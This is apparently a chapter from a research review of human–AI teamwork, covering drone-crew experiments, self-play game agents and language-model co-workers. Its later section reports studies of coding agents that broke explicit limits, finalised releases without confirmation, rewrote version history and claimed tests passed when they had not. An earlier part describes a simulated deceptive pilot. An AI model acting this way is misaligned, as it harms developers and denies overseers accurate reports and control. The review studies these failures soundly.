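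The two groups had almost identical team scores, 256 and 259. But the people who had heard that the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a team member, were more willing to work with it again, and reported less workload by the last mission. Their crews also made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other group. Cooke and colleagues interpret the suggestions as a sign of a need to control the machine. The evidence is weak because the overall difference was not statistically significant, and the pattern across missions was significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use.

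*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported preliminary signs that people ignored the supposed program and wrote to it tersely. The full results gave little support to this impression either. Crews with a supposed program exchanged about 109 messages per mission and the others about 102, which is not a reliable difference.

A bigger problem is that many participants may not have believed the story. At the end, the experimenters asked those who had been told that the pilot was synthetic whether they had suspected at any time that it was human, and 90 percent said yes. Cooke and colleagues point out that the question was leading. It may have planted the suspicion, so nobody can tell how many participants had suspected this before they were asked. At worst, the study compared people who doubted the story with people who had been told the truth. The differences in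 ratings suggest that the story still had some effect, but they can't show what effect a firm belief would have.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiment. It reports that crews with a supposedly synthetic pilot planned less and processed targets less efficiently, and concludes that merely believing the pilot was synthetic made planning harder. But the published accounts disagree about what the comparison crews experienced. According to Demir, McNeese and Cooke, in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, the experimenters told these crews that their pilot was a person in a remote location. The 2019 article says all three members saw one another when they signed their consent forms. If they did, familiarity with the pilot could explain some of the better planning.

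### Display failures, pilot failures and a cyber-attack

For the third experiment, the researchers went back to using a human who posed as the synthetic pilot. A trained experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot's limited vocabulary, which let the researchers choose when the "program" failed. Twenty crews flew ten missions each, in two sessions a week or two apart. The navigator and photographer had a sheet that explained how to write to the pilot.

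The researchers distinguished between automation failures and autonomy failures. In an automation failure, the pilot or the photographer lost part of a display, and the others had to supply the missing figures. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or did not anticipate what the crew needed. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a later study that used similar failures, gives the example of a pilot that keeps asking for information a colleague has already sent. The remedy was to keep sending the correct information until the pilot understood it.

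The crew faced a simulated cyber-attack near the end of the tenth mission. The pilot flew the drone towards a site known to be dangerous while reporting a different destination. In the later study, the crew could stop the attack only if the navigator or photographer reported it over a separate channel to an intelligence contact outside the crew.

Over the ten missions, the crews got better at the task, pushed more information and pulled less, and overcame more of the automation failures. But they overcame fewer of the autonomy failures and did poorly against the attack.

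A display failure is easier to tell the rest of the crew about because the person affected knows a number is missing. When the synthetic pilot misunderstands something, the others have to notice that its behaviour doesn't fit the situation. The attack was harder still because the pilot sent reassuring messages, which somebody had to check against the drone's actual course. But the crews faced only one attack, at the end of the busiest mission, so the deception may not be the only reason they handled it badly.

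The 2019 article describes two of the crews in more detail. The successful crew overcame every failure, including the attack, and all three members wrote more during each one. The other crew overcame a display failure by communicating, but its navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure, and its photographer apparently didn't realise the attack was happening.

### Rigid, unstable and metastable communication

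*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* links success in all three experiments to how repetitive a crew's communication is. A rigid crew keeps to the same pattern of messages whatever happens. An unstable crew has so little pattern that its members can't predict when they will hear from one another. A metastable crew, between these extremes, has recognisable routines but can switch from one to another when something unexpected happens. In the main experiment, the article classes the model's crews as rigid, the novices' as unstable and the experimenter's as metastable.

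To measure this, the researchers divide a mission into one-minute intervals and note whether each member sent a message in each. They then look for moments when all three members return to an earlier state at the same time. Determinism is the percentage of these recurrences that belong to a longer sequence repeating an earlier one, rather than being isolated coincidences. It ranges from 0 percent, when the crew never repeats a sequence, to 100 percent, when it repeats itself perfectly.

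In the main experiment, an example crew with the model had a determinism of 52 percent, one with a novice 34 percent, and one with the experimenter 47 percent. These figures describe single crews, but the article reports the same order for the groups. There is no fixed percentage at which a crew becomes metastable. The experimenter's crew was metastable at 47 percent, while the study of supposedly synthetic pilots uses a crew at 46 percent as its example of a less predictable crew, in contrast to one at 77.6 percent.

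In the example crew with the model, determinism also tended to be higher when none of the three was writing, so a high figure may partly reflect silence rather than rigidity. Of the two crews from the third experiment, the successful one had 48 percent determinism and the unsuccessful one 54 percent, which fits the idea that flexible crews handle failures better. But the article's text describes the successful crew as the more rigid of the two, which contradicts both the figures and the article's own conclusion.

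A crew plausibly needs some routine and the ability to abandon it. But the metastable crews in the main experiment also had an expert pilot working from a good script, which could have produced both the pattern of messages and the higher scores.

### Teaching a crew through its pilot

Johnson and colleagues tested entrainment more directly. They gave 30 crews one of three kinds of training, and then each crew flew five missions with an experimenter posing as the synthetic pilot. In one group, during a single 40-minute training mission, the pilot waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting important information, instead of the 60 seconds in the normal script. It then returned to the normal script for the real missions.

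These crews had a higher ratio of pushes to pulls than either of the other groups. They also processed targets more efficiently than crews with ordinary training, and overcame more autonomy failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected a benefit in automation failures but found none. The training slides for this group also encouraged people to share essential information, so the gains can't all be attributed to the pilot's example.

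Another group learned during training that the program was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence. After the five missions, they were more likely than the others to agree that they trusted the pilot. But a longer questionnaire about its ability, integrity and goodwill showed no difference, and the crews performed no better than those with ordinary training. People who know that a partner is unreliable may be less likely to lose patience with it, but they still need to know what to send and when.

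Johnson and colleagues think the synthetic pilot harmed its crews in the main experiment because it communicated poorly, and presumably not because it was artificial. Their results support this. The researchers told every group that its pilot was a program, and the training that helped included a change in the pilot's timing. However, the pilot was really a person, and the researchers already knew which facts each crew member needed at each target. A machine in a less orderly job would have to work that out itself.

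### Is the machine a teammate?

People are quick to treat a computer as part of a team. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes a laboratory experiment with 56 participants. Those who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to see themselves as a team with it. Nass was much more sceptical by 2007, when he and Groom argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy, and people will reject them as teammates. The two positions are compatible because people can readily accept a computer or robot as a teammate and later regret it.

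Groom and Nass wanted researchers to consider other ways of organising people and robots. Asiala and McCarthy (2025), in *Team Training in the Age of AI*, credit them with a comparison to dog-handling teams. A dog does things its handler can't, but the handler supervises it, and nobody expects the dog to take part in planning as an equal. Other researchers, such as Shneiderman, reject the teammate metaphor altogether and prefer to call the machine a tool. Asiala and McCarthy consider the question unsettled. They think it may be a mistake to assume that a machine needs the same skills as a human team member, and call for new theories that address the differences.

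The drone experiments support part of Groom and Nass's case. The synthetic pilot had almost no model of what its colleagues were doing, and its crews performed worse as a result. The experiments give less support to the prediction that people will reject such a partner. Participants who were told that their pilot was synthetic liked it more, although that pilot was a person with ordinary human abilities, and many participants may have guessed this. The job also doesn't seem to require a sense of self, since a pilot that sends the altitude before the photographer asks for it is a better colleague with or without one.

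Cooke's group draws the opposite lesson from the same weakness, arguing that designers should train machines in the principles of teamwork and that people should learn how to communicate with machines. This makes sense for the drone task, because the pilot's job includes negotiating with the photographer. A program can't do that job as a mere tool unless somebody redesigns the job, for example by letting the photographer set the altitude directly.

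Treating the pilot like a working dog would also mean redesigning the crew. One of the people would have to keep track of what information the program has, anticipate what it will need, and have the authority to overrule it. The navigator and photographer already did some of this work when they wrote messages following a template, but they did it as the pilot's equals, on top of their own tasks. None of these experiments included a designated handler, so they can't show whether the extra supervision would be worth a person's time.

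## Game-playing AI partners that do well alone and badly with people

The synthetic pilot did its job worse than human novices did, so its crews may have struggled simply because they had a weak member. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied the built-in computer player in Dash and Dine, a game within Super Mario Party in which players fetch ingredients for a recipe. The computer player was better at the game than almost everyone it played with, but teams that received it as a member did worse.

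Each participant first played four one-minute rounds alone. Bruce Kogut told Harvard Business Review in 2024 that people collected 6.4 ingredients per round on average and the computer player 7.5, and that only 3 percent of people beat it. The researchers then formed 110 teams of two and put two teams on each screen, so players had to avoid running into the other team as well as their own partner. The teams played 12 rounds, and after the sixth, the computer player replaced one member of some teams.

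In the next round, these teams collected 8 percent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the following four rounds and closed in the last one. Over all six rounds, it came to about three ingredients per team. That loss is small, but if solo scores simply added up, replacing an average person with the computer player would have raised a team's output by about 9 percent. Even in the last round, the mixed teams only matched the unchanged teams, so they were apparently getting little benefit from their better player.

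According to Columbia Business School, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements once a computer player joined, and they bumped into teammates more often. This loss of interpredictability spread beyond the team with the new member. Kogut reported that all-human teams sharing a screen with a mixed team also did worse in the first round after the change, and that their losses contributed as much to the joint decline as the mixed teams' losses.

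Trust and effort also fell. In surveys, 84 percent of respondents preferred to play with their human teammates, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. Kogut thinks the machine made teams less sociable, which lowered people's motivation, effort and trust. Lower effort alone would reduce a team's output, so the collisions may not explain all of the decline.

The less skilled a team's human players were, the more the computer player hurt the team's performance. Teams of highly skilled players collected slightly more ingredients after it joined, and Columbia's account suggests that their routines helped them integrate it. Kogut advises managers to pair AI with their most skilled workers first, but one-minute rounds of a video game are limited evidence for that advice.

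Any change of partner disrupts a team, so a new human might have caused some of the same loss. According to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also assigned new hires at random, which would provide a comparison, but the 8 percent figure compares mixed teams with teams that didn't change at all. The quick recovery is also what one would expect if unfamiliarity caused part of the trouble.

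### Conventions that strangers don't share

The Super Mario experiment doesn't show why the computer player was hard to work with, but researchers who train their own agents have identified one possible cause. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which a program plays a huge number of games with copies of itself and keeps whatever earns a higher score. In chess and Go, this produces superhuman players.

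Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why the method is riskier when the players are on the same side. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the best possible opponent, so an opponent's mistake helps it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent plans for the best possible partner. It chooses a move that would earn 8 points if the partner chose perfectly, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

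A partner can also play sensibly and still choose the wrong action, because agents that train together settle on conventions. A convention is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if all partners follow it, such as driving on the left. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, with 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 points for the tenth.

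Two copies that train together might settle on the fourth lever and earn 1 every time. Another pair might settle on the seventh. If a member of one pair then plays with a member of the other, they earn nothing. With an unfamiliar partner, nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from one another, so a player can only pick among them at random, and the partner has a one-in-nine chance of picking the same one:

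expected payoff from one of the nine levers = 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11

expected payoff from the odd lever = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

The odd lever is the better choice because both players can identify it from the payoffs alone. It would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.2. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because two copies of the same agent can earn 1 with another lever.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the goal of training. Let J(A, B) be the average score when one player follows policy A (a complete rule for choosing moves) and the other follows policy B. Self-play maximises J(A, B), whereas other-play maximises the average of J(A, φ(B)), where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. A pair that always pulls the fourth lever then averages 0.11, while a pair that always pulls the odd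 lever still scores 0.9.

Hu and colleagues argue that if all designers used this method, none could do better by switching to another, though *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal. Someone must also tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the game unchanged. The method deliberately ignores the labels that people use to coordinate. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same famous landmark, and a person facing ten levers might well try the one at the left end.

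Hanabi, a cooperative card game, gives agents much more room to invent conventions. Players build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A player can spend one of eight tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number, and earns a token back by discarding a card. Three misplayed cards end the game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. It treated playing with strangers as a separate problem, probably harder than playing with partners who have agreed on a strategy.

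Hints are scarce, so giving them extra meanings is useful. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner interpreted the hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-play shuffled the colours separately for each agent during training, which made it harder for agents to develop private meanings for particular colours. The average score between agents rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable.

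Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost by misplaying three cards in 45 percent of games with the other-play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, so its score with near-copies poorly predicted its score with people.

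### Collisions in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues had tested self-play agents with people a year earlier, in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens. Some are so cramped that players easily collide, and others require a joint plan.

For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by trial and error with this program as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a population of other agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. Overall, the agent trained with the imitation program earned reliably more than either of the others. It did better than both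 in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction around a given stretch, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper pot and would wait for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the lower one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

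Inexperience could explain these failures without any clash of conventions. An agent that has always used the upper pot has hardly ever seen a half-filled lower one, so it may not know what to do. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, partly because training with a population should have made agents more robust and yet didn't solve the problem. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) later also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, and concluded that a lack of such practice accounts for most of the failures in Overcooked. The Overcooked results are therefore weaker evidence about conventions than they first seemed. The Hanabi results are stronger evidence, since Hu and colleagues could see two agents giving the same hint different meanings.

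### Which partners people prefer

Other-play improved Hanabi scores with people, but it didn't make people like the agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Participants didn't know which partner was which. Scores did not differ reliably between the two, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, probably because people were learning.

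A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), complicates this result. In it, 241 people played with a selection of eight agents. The final score was again only a weak predictor of whether people liked their partner. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, such as discarding a card it already knew it could play. But some learned agents, trained with a method called off-belief learning, received among the highest ratings for teamwork. The 2021 result therefore applies to one learned agent and doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general.

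### Testing the remedies

Designers have tried giving agents a model of human play, more varied training partners, or a rule against arbitrary conventions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared all of these approaches in Hanabi. They built stand-ins for human players from 147,621 games on a Hanabi website, first by imitation and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Entrants can use only 3,079 of those games, and each agent then plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins. A game with three misplayed cards scores zero in the challenge, whereas Hu and colleagues let players keep their points, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

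| Agent | Average with two players | Average with three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human games | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained with a model of human play as its partner | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Trained with a varied population of agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play kept close to human style | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
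| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions described | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

A model of human play works well when there is plenty of data. When the model is built from all the available games, the two-player score rises from 19.41 to 22.59, close to the stand-ins' own average of 22.76. This is partly because the stand-ins come from the same games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents built on human games did better with unfamiliar human partners than experts with over 500 hours of Hanabi play did. The paper adds that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so the experts may have had little practice with unfamiliar partners.

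Training agents with varied partners has had mixed results. The population-trained agent in the table learned with 36 agents, each saved at four stages of its training, and still did much worse than the leaders. The partners may not have varied in the right way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes, in which a human who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. A population-trained agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all played to maximise the score, so it had no practice with partners who had other preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports more success with training partners designed to follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one to beat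 the average score of people paired with a human expert, though the result was barely statistically significant.

With the stand-ins, other-play had a median score of 19 in two-player games but an average of only 13.91, presumably because many games ended in zero. Off-belief learning goes further in removing conventions. At its first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as though the partner had chosen them at random, so it relies only on what a hint literally shows. Each later level assumes a partner who plays like the level before, so some shared meaning can develop from a starting point that is the same for everyone. The fourth level had the best two-player score in the table without using any human games.

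The stand-ins are limited substitutes for people because they imitate one online community, whose members all use a published family of conventions, and their behaviour is fixed apart from their reactions within a game. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that real validation would require games with live people, which they had not yet run.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 5.43 in two-player games and 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions. In three-player games, it did better than every other entry, but it played only 100 games in each setting.

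*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on simpler games. In one, Alice can see an animal that a wall hides from Bob, who has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Using the light earns them 10 if they have agreed on what it means. Without an agreement, Bob's guess is right half the time and worth 0 on average, whereas removing the wall earns a certain 5.

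The leading models often used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention. Two much smaller models almost always removed the wall. Greater capability did not reliably make models more likely to remove it. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

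Hayler and colleagues added a short set of principles to the models' instructions, telling them to avoid any signalling code that they could swap for an equivalent one. This is the idea behind other-play, expressed in words. The agents then consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principles reduced coordination failures in six for one model and five for another. They also made the agents too cautious, so that they kept choosing the safe option even in games where partners could have built up a convention as they played. All the partners were language models, and a human partner might not follow the same principles.

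### Talk, time and stakes

If the players in the lever game could talk, one could say "the fourth" and they would both choose it. Hanabi restricts talk by rule, which makes it useful for isolating how partners interpret each other's moves. These games therefore probably exaggerate the harm that arbitrary conventions would do between partners who can discuss them. But talking helps only if somebody realises there is something to settle. In Klein and colleagues' example, Gary and Dave could talk and still had different ideas of what "the presentation" included. Professionals who worked with generative AI in Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues' *The Cybernetic Teammate* reported more positive emotions, so language may also change how people feel about a machine.

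The games are also short. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners, which the paper calls a limited version of a long partnership. More time would give people a chance to adapt, as they did in Overcooked, where they learned to step aside for an agent that always took the same route to the counter. The Overcooked agents couldn't learn from their human partners during play, so only the people adapted. After months of this, a person may coordinate smoothly with a machine that is no better a partner than it was on the first day, and may have to adapt again after a software update.

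The stakes were also low. Siu and colleagues' (2021) participants received a $10 gift card, with another $50 for the highest scorer, and nobody in any of these games could get hurt. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI assisted egocentrism*, Shirado (2025) made a driving game more lifelike. In 120 pairs, people remotely steered either real robotic vehicles or virtual ones in a game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to give way. The real vehicles encouraged people to return each other's courtesies, but when an assistance system steered the vehicles out of collisions, people drove more selfishly instead.

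## Language-model agents as co-workers: what goes unsaid and misunderstood

Unlike the synthetic drone pilot or a partner in Hanabi, a language-model agent can take a request in ordinary words, explain its plan and ask questions. But the person may leave out something the agent needs, and the agent may not ask for it.

### A person and an agent in one document

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) sets up a workspace where a person and an agent can each edit a shared document at any time and send each other messages. The three tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and drawing conclusions from tables of data. In the data task, the partners also share a notebook that runs code, while in the other two, each partner's searches stay private.

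The partners don't take turns. Either can send several messages in a row, or carry on working while the other types. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The agent then chooses whether to work on the task, send a message or wait.

Ninety-nine people with relevant skills or a real need for the work took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. They worked with an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They preferred the result they produced with the agent to that of a fully autonomous agent in 86 percent of cases for travel, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for the survey of earlier work.

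The autonomous agent had only the opening request. One traveller mentioned partway through that the flight had to be business class with a flat bed, and a traveller like that will naturally prefer a plan that meets the requirement. So the result shows that people have information an agent needs and don't put all of it in the first message. Nobody worked alone, so we can't conclude that people did better with the agent than they would have without it.

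Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with another language model playing the person, and gave each pair 30 steps to finish. On the travel task, the autonomous agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a plan 99 percent of the time. When the agent could also send messages, the rate fell to 68 percent. Making it first decide whether to act, write or wait raised the rate to 94 percent. The plans it finished with this decision step scored an average of 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the autonomous agent's, though these averages exclude runs that produced no plan. With GPT-4o on data analysis, adding messages lowered the score from 0.41 to 0.31, and adding the decision step raised it to 0.43. Messaging therefore helped these agents little, and sometimes hurt their results, until they had a way to decide when to use it.

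Three of the researchers then annotated the sessions with real users. They found communication failures in 65 percent and failures of situational awareness in 40 percent. (Situational awareness here means the agent's grasp of the task and the collaboration, not the operator's.) These were some of the more common or relevant failures:

| What the agent did | Share of real sessions |
|---|---|
| Gave no progress updates, or no notice that it had finished | 33% |
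| Acted without first confirming or announcing the action | 29% |
| Repeated or left out steps for lack of a plan | 27% |
| Worked without telling the person what it was doing | 23% |
| Took a critical action without confirmation | 18% |
| Summarised its actions inadequately | 14% |
| Repeated questions, neglecting earlier answers | 13% |
| Did not ask when the request was ambiguous or insufficient | 11% |

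Some of these failures are easy to fix. Shao and colleagues point out that an interface showing the agent's actions as they happen would address much of the agent's silence. The last figure may be too low, because an annotator is unlikely to notice that the agent should have asked a question if the ambiguity never becomes apparent.

The researchers also measured how evenly the partners took the initiative, for example by proposing a step or asking a concrete question. If p is the person's share of such messages and q is the agent's, the score is

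H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

In one travel-planning session, the person took the initiative six times and the agent five, which gives a score of 0.994 for how evenly they shared it. A three-to-one split gives 0.811, and the score is zero if one partner never takes the initiative. Surveying earlier work had the lowest average score, at 0.63, and the lowest user satisfaction, at 3.06 out of 5. These users often knew the field and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they ended up giving step-by-step instructions. But an even split is not good in itself, since travel planning had the highest average score, at 0.88, while people were happiest with data analysis, where the agent did most of the work and they supplied new questions.

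Professional travel planners and data analysts also tried a version that forced them to take turns with the agent. In both tasks, 70 percent preferred working without turns. Practice may explain some of this preference, because all the participants used the turn-taking version first.

### An assumption that nobody mentions

Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to compare last month's average waiting times at two clinics, because she wants to move staff to the slower one. Each clinic had 100 patients. At Clinic A, 40 gave up and went home, and the spreadsheet has "left" in place of their waiting times.

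1. The manager's request doesn't mention these patients. She knows that some people leave, but it doesn't occur to her that this affects the average.
2. The agent can't average a word, so it deletes the 40 rows. This is an ordinary way to clean data, and the agent doesn't mention it.
3. The 60 remaining patients at Clinic A waited 30 minutes on average, and the 100 at Clinic B waited 45. The agent draws a chart and recommends moving staff to Clinic B.
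4. The agent reports that it has cleaned the data and compared the waiting times at both clinics.

Everything in the report is true, but if the 40 patients waited 90 minutes before giving up, the average wait at Clinic A was (60 × 30 + 40 × 90) / 100 = 54 minutes, and the staff should go there instead. The manager's only clue is the word "cleaned", and she takes the lack of questions as a sign that the data were straightforward. Klein and colleagues described this kind of breakdown in common ground.

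One question at step 2 would have prevented this, and agents do sometimes ask it. In a Collaborative Gym session about Covid-19 and births, the agent told the user it had found text in a column that should have held numbers, and asked whether to remove those rows, replace the values or do something else. The user told it to remove the rows.

### When agents ask, and what they ask

How often agents ask for clarification depends heavily on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and manages its use of tools). They ran every combination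 three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
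| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents usually fail to finish when the goal is missing, so the user can see that something is wrong. When the constraints are missing, they finish as often as usual but break a rule nearly every time, and a user who forgot to state a rule would have received finished work with nothing obviously wrong with it. The scoring is harsh, because agents are judged by rules that nobody told them, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that gave access to forbidden material. The 4.7 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work, and it would be unfair to call most of these runs disobedient.

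Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent in the fourth, but nobody answered them. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version. This raised the share of fully successful runs from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked in those runs. An agent with no sign that a rule exists has little reason to ask about it, so even agents that ask better questions would still depend partly on users to state the rules.

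The timing of questions matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three slightly older models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the work, respectively. In the clinic example, the agent could easily have drawn the chart by then.

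Asking more questions does not always help. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with a simulated user. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed 38 percent of the time, and Gemini models asked for too little 31 percent of the time. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26 percent of these trials, and in 48 percent of the ones that failed. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, although a confusing task could lead to both poor questions and failure. Agents also often packed several questions into one.

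Some of this seems to be trainable. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model rewarded for asking questions that were relevant to a programming task and that a user could plausibly answer. It did about as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The users were again simulated, and the model asked all its questions before the work began, which would not have helped with a problem like the word "left" that turns up only when somebody opens the file.

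### What developers object to

The best field evidence comes from programming, where some developers publish complete logs of their sessions. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, across 1,639 projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and kept 16,118 after a second check. An episode could fall into more than one category.

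The most common complaint, in 38 percent of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. For instance, one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 27 percent, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Nearly half of these cases began with a gap in the request, which the agent filled with something plausible. One developer asked for "pagination", meaning pages to click through, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled.

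Inaccurate reports made up 23 percent of the episodes. In these, the agent claimed that a feature worked, or that an upload or a test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of them the agent had also broken a constraint, sometimes while claiming to have followed it. These inaccurate reports are more serious than the clinic report, which left something out but said nothing false. The logs can't show false reports that the developer believed.

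These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents violate constraints in 38 percent of sessions. Complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests more readily than it rewards honest reporting or following a developer's particular wishes. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it.

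In about 90 percent of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer and some lost trust. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for most of these, because the agent crossed an explicit limit the developer had set on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a software release without the confirmation it needed. Another rewrote the project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Nine of the eleven affected the wider project or systems outside it, where changes are harder to undo than in a local file. Eleven cases in more than 16,000 is a small number, and the count is uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the human experts' only 64 percent of the time.

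Tang and colleagues also report that in 91 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. This is limited evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because an episode counted only if it contained an objection or correction. An agent that noticed its own mistake and quietly fixed it would usually not appear in the data.

Long conversations create a further difficulty, because an agent has to carry early instructions forward. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces, with the general question in the opening message and one more detail in each later piece. Models did worse when instructions arrived this way. Since they ended up with the same information, the drop in performance must come from how it was delivered. In real sessions, forgetting seems to be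 a smaller problem than failure to follow an instruction. Tang and colleagues attribute 4 percent of episodes to lost context, such as an agent deleting a file the developer had earlier asked it to keep, and 36 percent to an agent that had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it. They could not determine the cause of another 27 percent, some of which may also have been forgetting.

Violated constraints accounted for 49 percent of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work, and 32 percent in code editors, where they work more closely with the agent. Command-line users objected less often per message, but when damage occurred, it more often reached systems outside the project. The two groups also used different agents and did different jobs, so closer supervision may not fully explain these differences.

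### Why the results for human–AI teams differ

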